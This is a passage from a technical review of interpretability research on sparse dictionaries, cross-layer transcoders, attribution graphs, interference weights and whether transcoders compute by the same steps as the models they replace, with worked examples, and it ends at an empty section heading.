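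Attention is much harder, because each position can depend on all earlier ones. Fillingham and colleagues calculated that a full Jacobian for attention in GPT-2 small would have about 600 billion entries and take up 2.25 terabytes. Li avoided this by computing the derivative along one latent's direction at a time, which is feasible for analysing a trained SAE. Doing this at every training step would take more computation, because each active latent requires a separate pass.

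Their own proposal, the Staircase SAE, has no Jacobian penalty and works across whole transformer blocks. Each layer's SAE reuses all the latents of the earlier layers and adds some new ones, so a feature that passes through several layers can keep the same latent. Across whole blocks of the small model, Staircase SAEs scored 63 percent better than standard SAEs after dividing by the number of possible connections, but 29 percent worse without this adjustment. The adjustment favors large dictionaries. At the last block, a Staircase pair has 20 times as many possible connections as a standard pair, so its adjusted score is 89 percent better even though its raw score is more than twice as bad. Fillingham and colleagues warn that adding inactive latents can inflate the adjusted score.

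Neither approach limits the number of connections a latent has across all inputs. The commenter who had raised the objection about scale later tried to set such a limit in *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*, which learns a fixed set of permitted connections for each latent and applies it to every input, across all layers of Pythia-70M.

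## Sparse connections across a whole model (2025 to 2026)

A Jacobian SAE covers one MLP layer, but a behaviour such as completing an acronym involves many layers and several token positions. In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues published a method that replaces all of a model's MLP layers with sparsely active latents, then draws a graph of how those latents affect each other on one prompt. They applied it to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

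### Cross-layer transcoders

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has one set of latents for each MLP layer. A latent reads the residual stream at its own layer, like a latent in an ordinary transcoder, but it can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and of every later one. With $x^\ell$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $\hat{y}^\ell$ for the rebuilt MLP output,

$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

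JumpReLU sets values below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. One cross-layer latent can represent a feature that ordinary transcoders would repeat at each layer. This shortens the paths in the graph, but the graph can then omit steps that the original model takes.

The training loss has a reconstruction term for every layer and a sparsity penalty:

$$\sum_\ell \lVert \hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell, i} \tanh\!\left(c\, \lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell \rVert\, a_i^\ell\right).$$

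Tanh rises quickly for small activations and then levels off near 1, so the penalty approximates the number of active latents more closely than the usual sum of activations does. Like an ordinary transcoder's penalty, it does not depend on how latents connect to each other.

The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million latents, with an average of 88 active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5 percent. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million latents and an error of 21.7 percent. When the CLT's output replaced all the MLP layers of the 18-layer model, the resulting model chose the same next token as the original on 50 percent of test prompts. The test excluded easy cases, which the original model predicted with more than 80 percent confidence.

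*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) improved CLT training by setting the total number of active latents directly and letting training distribute them across layers. The resulting CLT explained more of the variance than the JumpReLU version while using 20 percent fewer active latents, and it had far fewer latents that never fire. This makes the representation sparser but doesn't necessarily make the connections between latents sparser.

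### The graph for one prompt

A replacement model that agrees with the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt. They add the CLT's reconstruction error back at every layer and token position as a fixed vector. They also freeze the attention patterns (how strongly each head attends to each earlier position) and the normalisation denominators at their values from the original run. The local replacement model then reproduces the original's activations and output exactly on that prompt.

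Freezing also makes the effect of one latent on another linear. An attention head with a fixed pattern only applies a fixed matrix to what it moves, so the only remaining nonlinearity is each latent's threshold. The edge from a source latent $s$ to a target latent $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ adds up all the linear paths from its decoder directions to the target's encoder direction. Some paths go straight along the residual stream and others pass through attention heads. Suppose a latent on an earlier word has activation 4. A head attends to that word with strength 0.5, and its matrix turns the latent's output into 0.3 along the target's encoder direction. Then $w$ is 0.15 and the edge is 0.6. On another prompt, where the head attends to the word with strength 0.1, the same activation gives an edge of only 0.12.

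An attribution graph has nodes for the active latents, the token embeddings, the reconstruction errors and the candidate next tokens. The weights of the edges into a latent add up to its input before the threshold. In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to latents that promote the matching letters, and from there to latents that promote "DAG".

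The graph leaves out how the model determines where to attend. For a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku traces the answer "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally". The model presumably attended to that word because "Aunt" came just before it, but the graph doesn't show this. Similarly, the graph for a multiple-choice question shows the model copying the letter of the correct option but not how it identified that option as correct.

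Error nodes are another gap. They feed into latents but have no incoming edges, so tracing stops at them. When a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the team could not determine what had triggered the refusal. The graph also omits inactive latents, even when an answer depends on one latent switching another off.

### Thinning the graph after training

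Even for a short prompt, the full graph is far too large to read, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. They first take the absolute values of the edges into each node and divide them by their sum. Edges of 3, 1 and −1 become 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, so a path with edges of 0.6 and 0.5 has strength 0.3. If $A$ now stands for the matrix of these normalised edges, the total influence of each node on each other node, over paths of every length, is

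$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

The algorithm keeps the most influential nodes that together account for about 80 percent of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98 percent of the influence in the remaining graph. This typically cuts nodes about tenfold and edges about 500-fold. The table shows the result for one acronym prompt at several node thresholds. Completeness is the share of the input to the important nodes that comes from nodes in the graph, counting errors and pruned nodes as missing.

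| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

At the default setting, the 55 remaining nodes leave 30 percent of this input unexplained. Larger graphs still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges after pruning, and the researchers then select by hand the parts they find most informative.

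The CLT's training does not reduce the number of edges, and pruning only leaves some of them out of the graph. Suppose a latent receives 2.0 from one source and 0.03 from each of 90 others. The weak edges add up to 2.7, more than the strong one. Any pruning threshold must either keep all 90 weak edges or leave out more than half of the latent's input. A dictionary with few connections before pruning would avoid this problem, but no term in the CLT's loss favours one.

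### Virtual weights and interference

An attribution graph describes one prompt. The part of $w_{s\to t}$ that is the same on every prompt is the virtual weight. For a source latent at layer $\ell_s$ and a target at layer $\ell_t$, it is

$$V_{st} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} W_{\text{dec}}^{s \to \ell},\; W_{\text{enc}}^{t} \Big\rangle.$$

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) explain why most of these weights are hard to interpret. When a network squeezes many features into few dimensions, the weights between those features have to share those dimensions. Some of the weights carry out a computation, and others exist only because feature directions overlap. Olah, Turner and Conerly call the second group interference weights, and report that avoiding them was their main reason for turning to attribution graphs.

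A graph can be clean on one input even when the global weights are noisy. Suppose a network copies five features through two dimensions, with their directions at equal angles, like the points of a pentagon. The weight from each feature to its own copy is 1, to the two neighbouring features 0.31, and to the two opposite features −0.81. If only the first feature is active, with value 1, the five outputs receive 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. A bias of −0.31 followed by a ReLU leaves 0.69 for the first output and zero for the others.

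The attribution graph for this input has a single edge, because only one output is active. The table of global weights has 25 non-zero entries, and 20 of them are interference. The largest interference weights are nearly as big as the useful ones, so dropping small weights would not be enough to remove the interference. Olah and colleagues built a more elaborate toy model in which the useful and interfering weights overlap in size. They also trained two copies of a simpler toy model from different random starting points. The useful weights were clearly positive in both copies, while the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other.

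Large models have weights that look like interference too. Ameisen and colleagues computed the virtual weights of 1,000 latents in the 18-layer model and checked about 150 million tokens for cases where both latents in a pair were active. Even among the largest positive weights, beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion joined latents that were never active together. Some of those pairs may be active together on text outside the sample.

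One remedy is the adjustment for how often and how strongly two latents fire together. For a source $i$ and a target $j$, the team's preferred version is

$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij},$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over text and TWERA stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution. Suppose a pair of latents has a virtual weight of 2 but never fires together. Its TWERA is 0. Another pair has a virtual weight of only 0.01, and the fraction in the formula is 5, so its TWERA is 0.05 and it ranks above the first pair. The measure therefore does more than filter out interference, since it also promotes connections that are almost absent from the weights. *Circuit Insights* (2025) objects on this ground that the result depends on the dataset and is not a reliable account of the weights. TWERA also misses inhibition. If one latent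 always keeps another switched off, the two never fire together, and the weight responsible gets a score of 0.

Another remedy is to study a narrow kind of input. The researchers ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on 10,000 addition problems of the form "a+b=", with both numbers below 100, and kept only latents active on at least ten of them. Most virtual weights between these latents made sense. For example, latents that promote a number ending in 5 receive input from latents for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and from latents for adding a number ending in 7 to one ending in 8. These weights stay the same across the whole domain and are the paper's best evidence that a readable global circuit exists, though they cover only one very regular task.

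### Interference measured in a trained transformer

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) tested whether the suspicious weights in a real language model do harm, which the toy models and the co-activation counts had left open. They replaced the MLP of a one-layer transcoder-free transformer with 2.9 million parameters with a transcoder of 4,096 latents. They then wrote out all of the roughly 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, latents and outputs, including those that determine attention.

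They scored weights in two ways. Effectiveness estimates how much removing a weight changes the model's predictions. Helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss when the weight is removed, so a weight with negative helpfulness makes predictions worse. Helpfulness is the more direct test, but it takes too much computation to measure for every weight, so they measured it on samples.

The token "IN", which occurs inside words in capitals such as "ACETYLCHOLINE", shows interference clearly. Its largest direct weight to an output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight can only make predictions worse. Sorting the weights of "IN" by effectiveness instead put plausible capitalised endings at the top. The largest raw weights are not always misleading. For a latent that responds to Chinese text, they already pointed to Chinese characters and punctuation.

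Removing the least effective 70 percent of the 331 million weights raised the loss by 0.01, from about 3.38, and removing 85 percent raised it by 0.07. But the remaining 15 percent is still about 50 million weights, 17 times as many as the original model has parameters. Keeping only 1 percent, which is close to the original model's parameter count, made the model much worse.

A better way of ranking weights probably won't solve this. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, nearly half had positive average helpfulness. About 2.4 percent of weights would supply 90 percent of the total help, but supplying 99 percent would take 13.6 percent. These estimates add up the effects of removing weights one at a time, and removing many together could do more damage. Turner, Wu and Batson suspect that the problem is the choice of units, since a model can be dense when described by tokens and latents but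 sparse in some other description. If so, removing interference is necessary for a readable global account but not sufficient.

Ranking does matter for smaller problems. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) learns which weights to keep by testing them in groups, which accounts for how weights interact when several are removed. On a toy model with a 128 by 128 matrix of virtual weights, it separated useful from harmful weights so well that the pruned model had a lower loss than the original.

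### Learning the connections during training

All of these methods start from a dictionary that is already trained. In 2025, Drori, who had raised the objection about scale against JSAEs, tried instead to train dictionaries to have few connections, using a CLT for the MLP layers and SAEs for the attention outputs at every layer of Pythia-70M.

In simplified form, the virtual weights from an earlier dictionary $u$ to a later one $d$ make up the matrix $V_{ud} = W_{\text{enc}}^{d}\, W_{\text{dec}}^{u}$. Drori multiplied each such matrix, entry by entry, by a mask $M_{ud}$ of zeros and ones. A zero removes the connection on all inputs. Gradient descent can't adjust a yes-or-no choice directly, so Drori trained a score between 0 and 1 for each connection. The mask entry is 1 if the score is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, but training calculates gradients as if the entry were the score itself.

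The dictionaries run in two ways at each training step. In the ordinary pass, every dictionary reads the model's real activations. In the sparsely connected pass, each latent computes its value only from the earlier latents it may connect to, one layer after another:

$$\tilde{F}_d = \sigma\Big(\sum_{u} (M_{ud} \odot V_{ud})\, \tilde{F}_u\Big).$$

Here $\tilde{F}$ stands for the latents' activations, $\odot$ for multiplication entry by entry and $\sigma$ for the rule that keeps the largest latents. Suppose three earlier latents have activations of 3, 2 and 1, and their virtual weights to a later latent are 0.5, 0.02 and −0.4. Without a mask, the later latent receives 1.14. If the mask removes the middle connection, the later latent depends on two latents instead of three and receives nearly the same total, 1.1.

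The loss has four terms: the reconstruction error in the ordinary pass, the reconstruction error in the sparsely connected pass, a term that keeps the sparsely connected pass faithful to the ordinary one, and a penalty on the number of connections. Drori kept the ordinary pass for two reasons. Early in training, errors in the first layers would corrupt the input to all the later ones, so the sparsely connected pass alone would give a poor training signal. The sparsely connected pass could also learn to rebuild the activations by steps that the original model doesn't use, whereas the ordinary pass stays close to the model because each dictionary reads real activations.

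This sparsity is stricter than a JSAE's, which concerns only local edges. A masked connection is exactly zero on every token, so counting connections needs no threshold. The remaining weights can also be negative, so the method can represent the inhibition that TWERA misses. But the mask does not cover attention patterns or normalisation scales, which the sparsely connected pass still takes from the original model, and every latent can read the token embeddings through a dense, unmasked path.

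Drori trained versions with different penalties and compared their reconstruction errors. Versions with more connections per latent had lower error, but even well-connected ones did worse than dictionaries trained in the standard way. This is because the sparsely connected pass feeds each layer's reconstruction errors into the next, and these errors build up even when the mask allows every connection.

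Another problem was that many latents died, meaning they never activated on about a million test tokens. A similar number died in standard dictionaries trained with the same code, which suggests a basic flaw in the training setup, but even more died in the sparsely connected pass. A comparison of error against number of connections is hard to interpret when much of the dictionary is unused.

Drori also looked at individual latents in a version with about 100 connections per latent. Many were readable, such as one for capitalised words after "of", one for function definitions in code and one for line breaks in lists of categories. He could find no pattern in at least one. The connections often made sense too.

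He concluded that the results looked vaguely reasonable and had hardly changed his view of whether the approach could work. He doubted that the connections gave much more insight than the largest virtual weights between standard dictionaries, though he had not compared the two. He expected a clear gain in readability only with fewer than about 20 connections per latent. His reading is fair, because the experiment showed that such dictionaries can be trained but not that a few connections can accurately describe a model's computation. Olah and colleagues nevertheless pointed to his mask as a possible way to separate useful weights from interference.

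Memory is another obstacle. Each pair of dictionaries has a mask with one entry for every pair of latents, so memory use grows with the square of both the dictionary size and the number of layers. Drori suggested using data on which latents fire together to pick, say, 1,000 candidate connections per latent and learning masks only for those. This would save memory but exclude inhibitory connections between latents that never fire together, unless the selection allowed for them.

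### Split latents and supernodes

Feature splitting, like absorption, adds connections, because a later latent that uses a general feature must read from every piece of it. A mask can't fix this, because if the dictionary has several hundred latents for separate animals and a later latent depends on "animal", a penalty on connections will either leave hundreds of them or cut out some of the animals. Drori found cases where his dictionaries had split up the direction that the computation used.

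Large dictionaries split even simple output features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them, as a general "say 'during'" latent would be. The latents also became less general as the CLT grew, so a larger dictionary can have more connections even if it reconstructs better.

The researchers group similar latents into what they call supernodes. In the acronym example, three latents respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, and all three promote the same later latents. Only the initial letter matters on this prompt, so the researchers treat the three as one node. If each of the three has edges to the same four latents, and those four also form a supernode, twelve edges become one. The strength of the edge between two supernodes is the sum of the source latents' contributions, averaged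 over the target latents, with more weight given to targets that receive more of their input from outside their own supernode.

Supernodes make a graph easier to read but don't reduce the number of connections in the dictionary. The researchers choose the groups by hand for each prompt, and they found no automatic clustering method that covered all their cases. They acknowledge that grouping by hand takes a lot of work and probably loses information. It also makes it harder to check whether a mechanism carries over to other prompts, where different members of a group may be active. A fixed mask needs groups that hold on every input, and groups chosen for one prompt don't meet that requirement.

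Drori suggested Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of increasing size so that the smallest ones have to keep general latents. This reduces splitting, but Bushnaq's objection about double counting still applies to a dictionary that holds both "elephant" and "animal". Drori thought his setup might be adapted to handle this, or that one could accept the double counting and rely on supernodes.

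### Learning edges from data

Two papers from 2026 look for sparse connections between layers by predicting one layer's latents from another's. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, leave the SAEs as they are and fit a regression. With $Z_i$ for the latents' activations at an earlier location on many inputs and $Z_j$ for those at a later one, their method, CircuitLasso, finds

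$$\hat{A} = \arg\min_A \lVert Z_j - A^\top Z_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert A \rVert_1.$$

The penalty on the sum of absolute coefficients sets most of them to exactly zero, and the nonzero ones are the edges. The method runs the model once on each input to collect activations, and needs no interventions or gradients through the model.

Yin and colleagues first tested CircuitLasso on model components rather than SAE latents, using 17 benchmark tasks with known circuits. They counted the edges that each method wrongly added or missed. CircuitLasso averaged 3.16 errors per task, compared with 2.98 for the best intervention-based method they tested, and took 16 seconds compared with 49. About four in five of its errors were missed edges. So on these small models, regression finds roughly the right connections quickly.

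There is no known circuit to compare SAE latents with. The team traced connections through the later layers of GPT-2 small, using 8,551 English sentences from a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical examples. A latent for words ending in "-self" had a counterpart in each layer from 8 to 12. One latent in layer 9 combined the concepts of two latents in layer 8. In layer 11, a latent responded only to "himself" and not to the other "-self" words that its predecessor responded to.

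Other edges were spurious. The regression linked the "-self" latent in layer 12 to a latent for hunger and thirst in layer 11, probably because the two kinds of word often appear in the same sentences. A regression coefficient measures how well one latent predicts another, not how much one would change if a researcher altered the other. Virtual weights measure a real path through the model, but they can be large for latents that are never active together. An edge supported by both kinds of evidence would be more credible than one supported by either alone.

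The team also removed gender cues from the profession classifier that Marks and colleagues had studied. On Pythia-70M, CircuitLasso took 37 seconds and reached 90.5 percent accuracy, compared with 258 seconds and 88.5 percent for the earlier method. However, this test used latents from a single layer, so it provides little evidence about the connections between layers.

Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) change the dictionaries themselves in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*. They train transcoders that map the residual stream at one layer to the next, starting at the last layer and working backwards. Each transcoder's output passes through the next layer's encoder, and the loss compares the resulting latents with those actually active there. This favours latents that predict the next layer's latents well, though the loss has no term for the number of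 connections.

To measure the effect, Kaneko and colleagues multiplied each layer's decoder by the next layer's encoder and calculated the share of each latent's total absolute weight that goes to its five strongest connections. In GPT-2 small, the share was 21 percent for SAEs, 32 percent for CLTs and 50 percent for their method. A control with the same amount of training but the usual dense target had a far lower share, so the gain comes from predicting latents. They acknowledge that this measure overlaps with their training objective.

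Even the figure for SAEs is surprisingly high, because each dictionary has about 12,000 latents in 768 dimensions, and small random overlaps should spread a latent's weight over thousands of others, as interference did in other models. The measure also doesn't separate computing from copying. Much of the residual stream passes unchanged from one layer to the next, so a latent can predict its own continuation almost perfectly without any computation. In one example, a latent for positive evaluations such as "excellent performance" kept a clear successor from layer 14 to layer 17 of GPT-2 Large. In other chains, a latent for speech split into one for content and one for attribution, and several attribution latents merged. These changes are closer to what a circuit is supposed to explain.

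## Sparse replacements that compute by other steps (2025 to 2026)

Transcoders and cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) replace a model's MLP layers, so the edges between their latents describe the model only if the replacement works the way the MLPs do. Shi and colleagues point out that the fixed weight between two transcoder latents is a property of the replacement, and that attributions come with no bound on how far the replacement differs from the model. A replacement is mechanistically faithful if it computes its output by the same steps as the model. Matching outputs don't guarantee this, since two sorting programs can return the same list by different steps. A sparsity penalty makes a mismatch in steps more likely, because it favors whichever steps need the fewest active latents.

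### A latent for a single data point

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained transcoders on a function whose mechanism he knew exactly. It takes the absolute value of each coordinate, which needs two ReLU neurons per coordinate:

$$y_i = |x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

In the training data, each coordinate was either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. With a tanh penalty on the activations, the transcoder learned almost exactly these two latents for each coordinate.

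Olah then made one input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$, appear again and again, for example in 5 percent of the training data. The transcoder now learned an extra latent that detects $p$ and writes $p$:

$$y \mathrel{+}= p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b).$$

The latents for the first three coordinates also changed to stay off on $p$. Olah calls the extra latent a datapoint feature. Such a latent would be correct if the original model had memorised $p$, as language models probably do with some texts. But the absolute-value function treats $p$ like any other input, so the transcoder had memorised a point that the model had not.

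This happens because the datapoint latent has a lower sparsity penalty. On $p$, the original mechanism uses three latents, each with an activation of 1 and a decoder direction of length 1. The datapoint latent produces the same output alone, with an activation of 1 and a decoder direction of length $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$. The reconstruction is perfect in both cases, but the datapoint latent lowers L0 from 3 to 1 and the sum of activations, weighted by decoder length, from 3 to 1.73. Olah found that datapoint latents appeared when the frequency of $p$ multiplied by the strength of the sparsity penalty was large enough.

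A version with hand-picked weights shows where the two mechanisms differ. The datapoint latent is $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$, and the latent for the first coordinate is $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 - x_3)$, with matching latents for the second and third. The table gives the first three outputs for inputs that are zero or positive.

| Input | Original function | Transcoder with a datapoint latent |
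|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| (2, 2, 2) | (2, 2, 2) | (4, 4, 4) |

If few coordinates are active at once, inputs like (1, 1, 0) are rare, and mistakes on them add little to the training loss. Inputs like (2, 2, 2) never occur in training. A trained transcoder would be a milder compromise than this one, but the training loss would push it in the same direction.

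### Copying the original's derivatives

The derivatives reveal the difference even on $p$ itself, where the outputs agree. For the first three inputs and outputs, the Jacobians there are

$$J_{\text{original}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{datapoint}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In the original function, a small rise in $x_2$ changes only $y_2$. In the transcoder it raises all three outputs, because one latent produces them together. Olah therefore proposed Jacobian matching, which adds the squared difference between the two matrices to the transcoder's loss:

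$$\lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}} \rVert_F^2.$$

The subscript $F$ means squaring every entry of the difference and adding up the results. Here six entries differ by 1, so the transcoder's penalty on $p$ is 6, while the original mechanism's would be 0. Computing full Jacobians at every training step would take too much computation, so Olah multiplies both matrices by the same random vector and compares the two products. On average this gives the same penalty, up to a constant. In the toy model, Jacobian matching removed the datapoint latent, although the latents for the three repeated coordinates remained slightly off.

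Jacobian matching differs from the Jacobian SAEs of Farnik and colleagues, whose penalty pushes the Jacobian's entries toward zero. In this example both penalties would favour the original mechanism, since its Jacobian has three non-zero entries and the datapoint latent's has nine. They favour different replacements when the MLP's real dependences are dense. If an output depends on three inputs with derivatives of 0.5 each, Jacobian matching penalises a replacement for dropping one of them, while a sparsity penalty rewards the omission. A Jacobian SAE also keeps the MLP in place, so it cannot swap in another mechanism.

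Olah presented the note as preliminary and listed two difficulties. A transcoder can match the Jacobian artificially by learning latents with large weights and very negative biases, which are barely active but have large gradients. Matching the Jacobian perfectly may also be the wrong goal. Suppose a model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features. When that feature is active, the MLP's Jacobian should have one strong direction for the feature and nine weak ones that are by-products of superposition. A good replacement would copy only the strong direction.

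### Derivatives of transcoders in language models

*Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* (Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares the Jacobians of a language model's MLP layer and its transcoder by flattening each into a vector and measuring the cosine similarity between the two. On the 18-layer model that Ameisen and colleagues had studied, larger transcoders matched the MLP's derivatives less well than smaller ones, even though larger transcoders usually have lower reconstruction error. The mismatch arises partly because a transcoder's Jacobian is a sum of one rank-one matrix per active latent, so its rank is at most L0. The paper's alternative, a set of small matrices of which only a few are active for each input, matched the derivatives better at the same L0.

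*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, October 2026) reported a similarity of about 0.3 for a transcoder in Gemma 3 4B, a Google language model with about four billion parameters. The latents that nearly copy one of the MLP's own neurons, in both what they read and what they write, also reached about 0.3 on their own, while the remaining latents reached only about 0.05. Given Olah's argument, nobody should expect a similarity of 1, but the MLP's own most active neurons, with the others set to zero and no training, matched or beat the transcoder in the later layers. The latents that don't copy neurons therefore seem to contribute little to copying the computation, although many of them respond to readable concepts, such as specific two-word phrases, that no single neuron represents.

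These comparisons cannot show which latents would be right, because nobody knows a real model's true units. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small language model on children's stories with 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer, only eight of which can be active at a time. Each layer's output is then a sum of eight known vectors, which is the structure a transcoder assumes. A transcoder with the same width and number of active latents reconstructed the layer with an error of 1 percent, but the average cosine similarity between a neuron's output vector and the closest latent was only 0.709. The similarity was 0.465 for an SAE trained on the layer's output, and would be about 0.24 for random directions. Training on the layer's input as well as its output therefore helped considerably, but even under these ideal conditions the transcoder did not recover the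 model's own units exactly.

### Skipping a step

An ordinary transcoder can differ only so much from the model in how it computes, because it replaces one MLP layer and must reproduce that layer's output. Olah compares this to forcing two sorting algorithms to have the same memory contents after every step, which would probably make them the same algorithm. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) must also reproduce every layer's output, but its early latents can write to later layers, so it can produce a later layer's result without the model's intermediate steps.

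Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, showed this with a two-layer network that they wired by hand. Its four inputs are 1 for true and −1 for false, and it computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), which is true when a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer has four neurons:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b - a - 1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d - c - 1).$$

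The second layer has one:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1).$$

If a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1, then e and g are 1, f and h are 0, and i is 1. If c changes to −1, g and i become 0. Every variable has its own direction in the residual stream, so the true circuit is unambiguous.

Lange and colleagues trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, it reconstructed both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer latents. Eight first-layer latents acted as a lookup table. Four each detected one of the four inputs for which the answer is true and wrote the outputs of both layers. The other four detected that one of the XORs was false. An ordinary transcoder trained on the same data kept the second step, and its second-layer latents read only e, f, g and h.

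An intervention on the network distinguishes the two accounts. If a researcher deletes e after the first layer in the example above, the second layer receives 1 instead of 2, and i falls to 0. But the CLT's graph predicts that i stays at 1, because the latent that writes i reads only a, b, c and d.

The CLT's penalty depends on the length of a latent's decoder directions joined into a single vector. A latent that writes a vector of length 1 to each of $N$ layers has a joined length of $\sqrt{N}$, while $N$ separate latents that each write to one layer have a total length of $N$. For the 12 layers of GPT-2 small, these lengths are about 3.5 and 12. The table compares three hand-built sets of latents for the example input, using the penalty $\tanh(\lVert W_{\text{dec}}\rVert\, a)$ for each latent.

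| | Separate latents for e, g and i | One latent for e and g, one for i | One latent for e, g and i |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active latents | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty | 2.28 | 1.65 | 0.94 |
| Edges into latents | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Steps from the inputs to i | 2 | 2 | 1 |

An ordinary transcoder could also merge e and g, so only the difference between the last two columns comes from skipping the step. If a CLT fixes the number of active latents instead of penalising them, the extra decoder directions add no penalty.

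The set of latents that skips the step also has the fewest edges. In the two-dimensional example at the start, the dictionary with fewer edges into its latents matched the MLP's own variables, but here the version with fewer edges has lost one of the model's variables. Because the edge count falls in both cases, it cannot by itself show whether the latents match the model's variables or omit one. Counting edges on a single input has the same problem with Olah's datapoint latent, which has three connections in and three out, the same total as the three latents it replaces. Telling these cases apart requires changing something inside the original model.

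A shortcut that covers every combination of inputs can need many latents. Four yes-or-no inputs have 16 combinations, but 20 have about a million, too many for a lookup table in any realistic dictionary. Lange and colleagues accept that larger problems may force a CLT to keep the intermediate steps. But a CLT only has to reconstruct its training text, so a shortcut for the most frequent combinations is enough to lower its loss, as with Olah's repeated data point.

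### Evidence from language models

Lange and colleagues trained a CLT and a set of ordinary transcoders on GPT-2 small, with about 10,000 latents per layer. The ordinary transcoders had about the same number of active latents in every layer. The CLT often had more than three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones, as one would expect if its early latents did computation that GPT-2 does in later layers.

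They also built attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B, a model with about two billion parameters, and summed how much each layer's latents contributed to the most likely next token. The total grew steadily with depth when they used ordinary transcoders, but nearly all of it came from the first two layers when they used a CLT. The two dictionaries came from different groups, so differences in training may explain some of this.

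Their most detailed case is the MIT licence, a standard software licence that contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" with near certainty. In the graph made with ordinary transcoders, latents for words about selling combine with latents that respond to lists of present-tense verbs. The verb latents were active on 11 of 20 other prompts with such lists and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing them in the model changed its prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on a licence that the researchers had made up. They found no counterpart to these latents in the CLT's graph. In that graph, the model recognises the licence and recites it, whereas in the transcoder graph it relies heavily on general grammar.

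The interventions support the second account because they show that a general verb direction affects the prediction. They don't prove that the model computes that direction as a separate step, and Lange and colleagues concede that the CLT could be right about this text. A commenter objected that the CLT may have missed one latent.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found a related pattern in two public CLTs. The more a latent wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron of the original MLP, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 depending on layer and model. They call this result preliminary. A latent can also represent a real computation without resembling any single neuron.

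The proposed remedies have had little testing. Lange and colleagues suggested either penalising the decoder for each layer separately, so that a latent writing to $N$ layers incurs a penalty of about $N$, or letting a latent write only to the next few layers. One practitioner who had already tried separate penalties on a model from the Qwen 3 family reported little change in how active latents were spread over the layers. This may be because once a latent is near tanh's ceiling of 1, a longer decoder adds almost nothing to the penalty, however its length is measured.

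There is also evidence in favour of CLTs. *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a joint post by researchers from five organisations, compared many kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. CLTs generally had the best replacement score, which is the share of influence on the output that a graph traces back to the input words rather than to reconstruction errors. But a latent that skips a step also traces the output back to the input, so the score cannot detect skipped steps. The same post describes a graph for the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", in which Gemma 2 2B activates latents for Texas and then latents that promote "Austin". The graph also has direct paths from Dallas to Austin. These could come from the model itself, which may have seen the two cities together many times, or only from the transcoders.

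### Whether matching behaviour is enough

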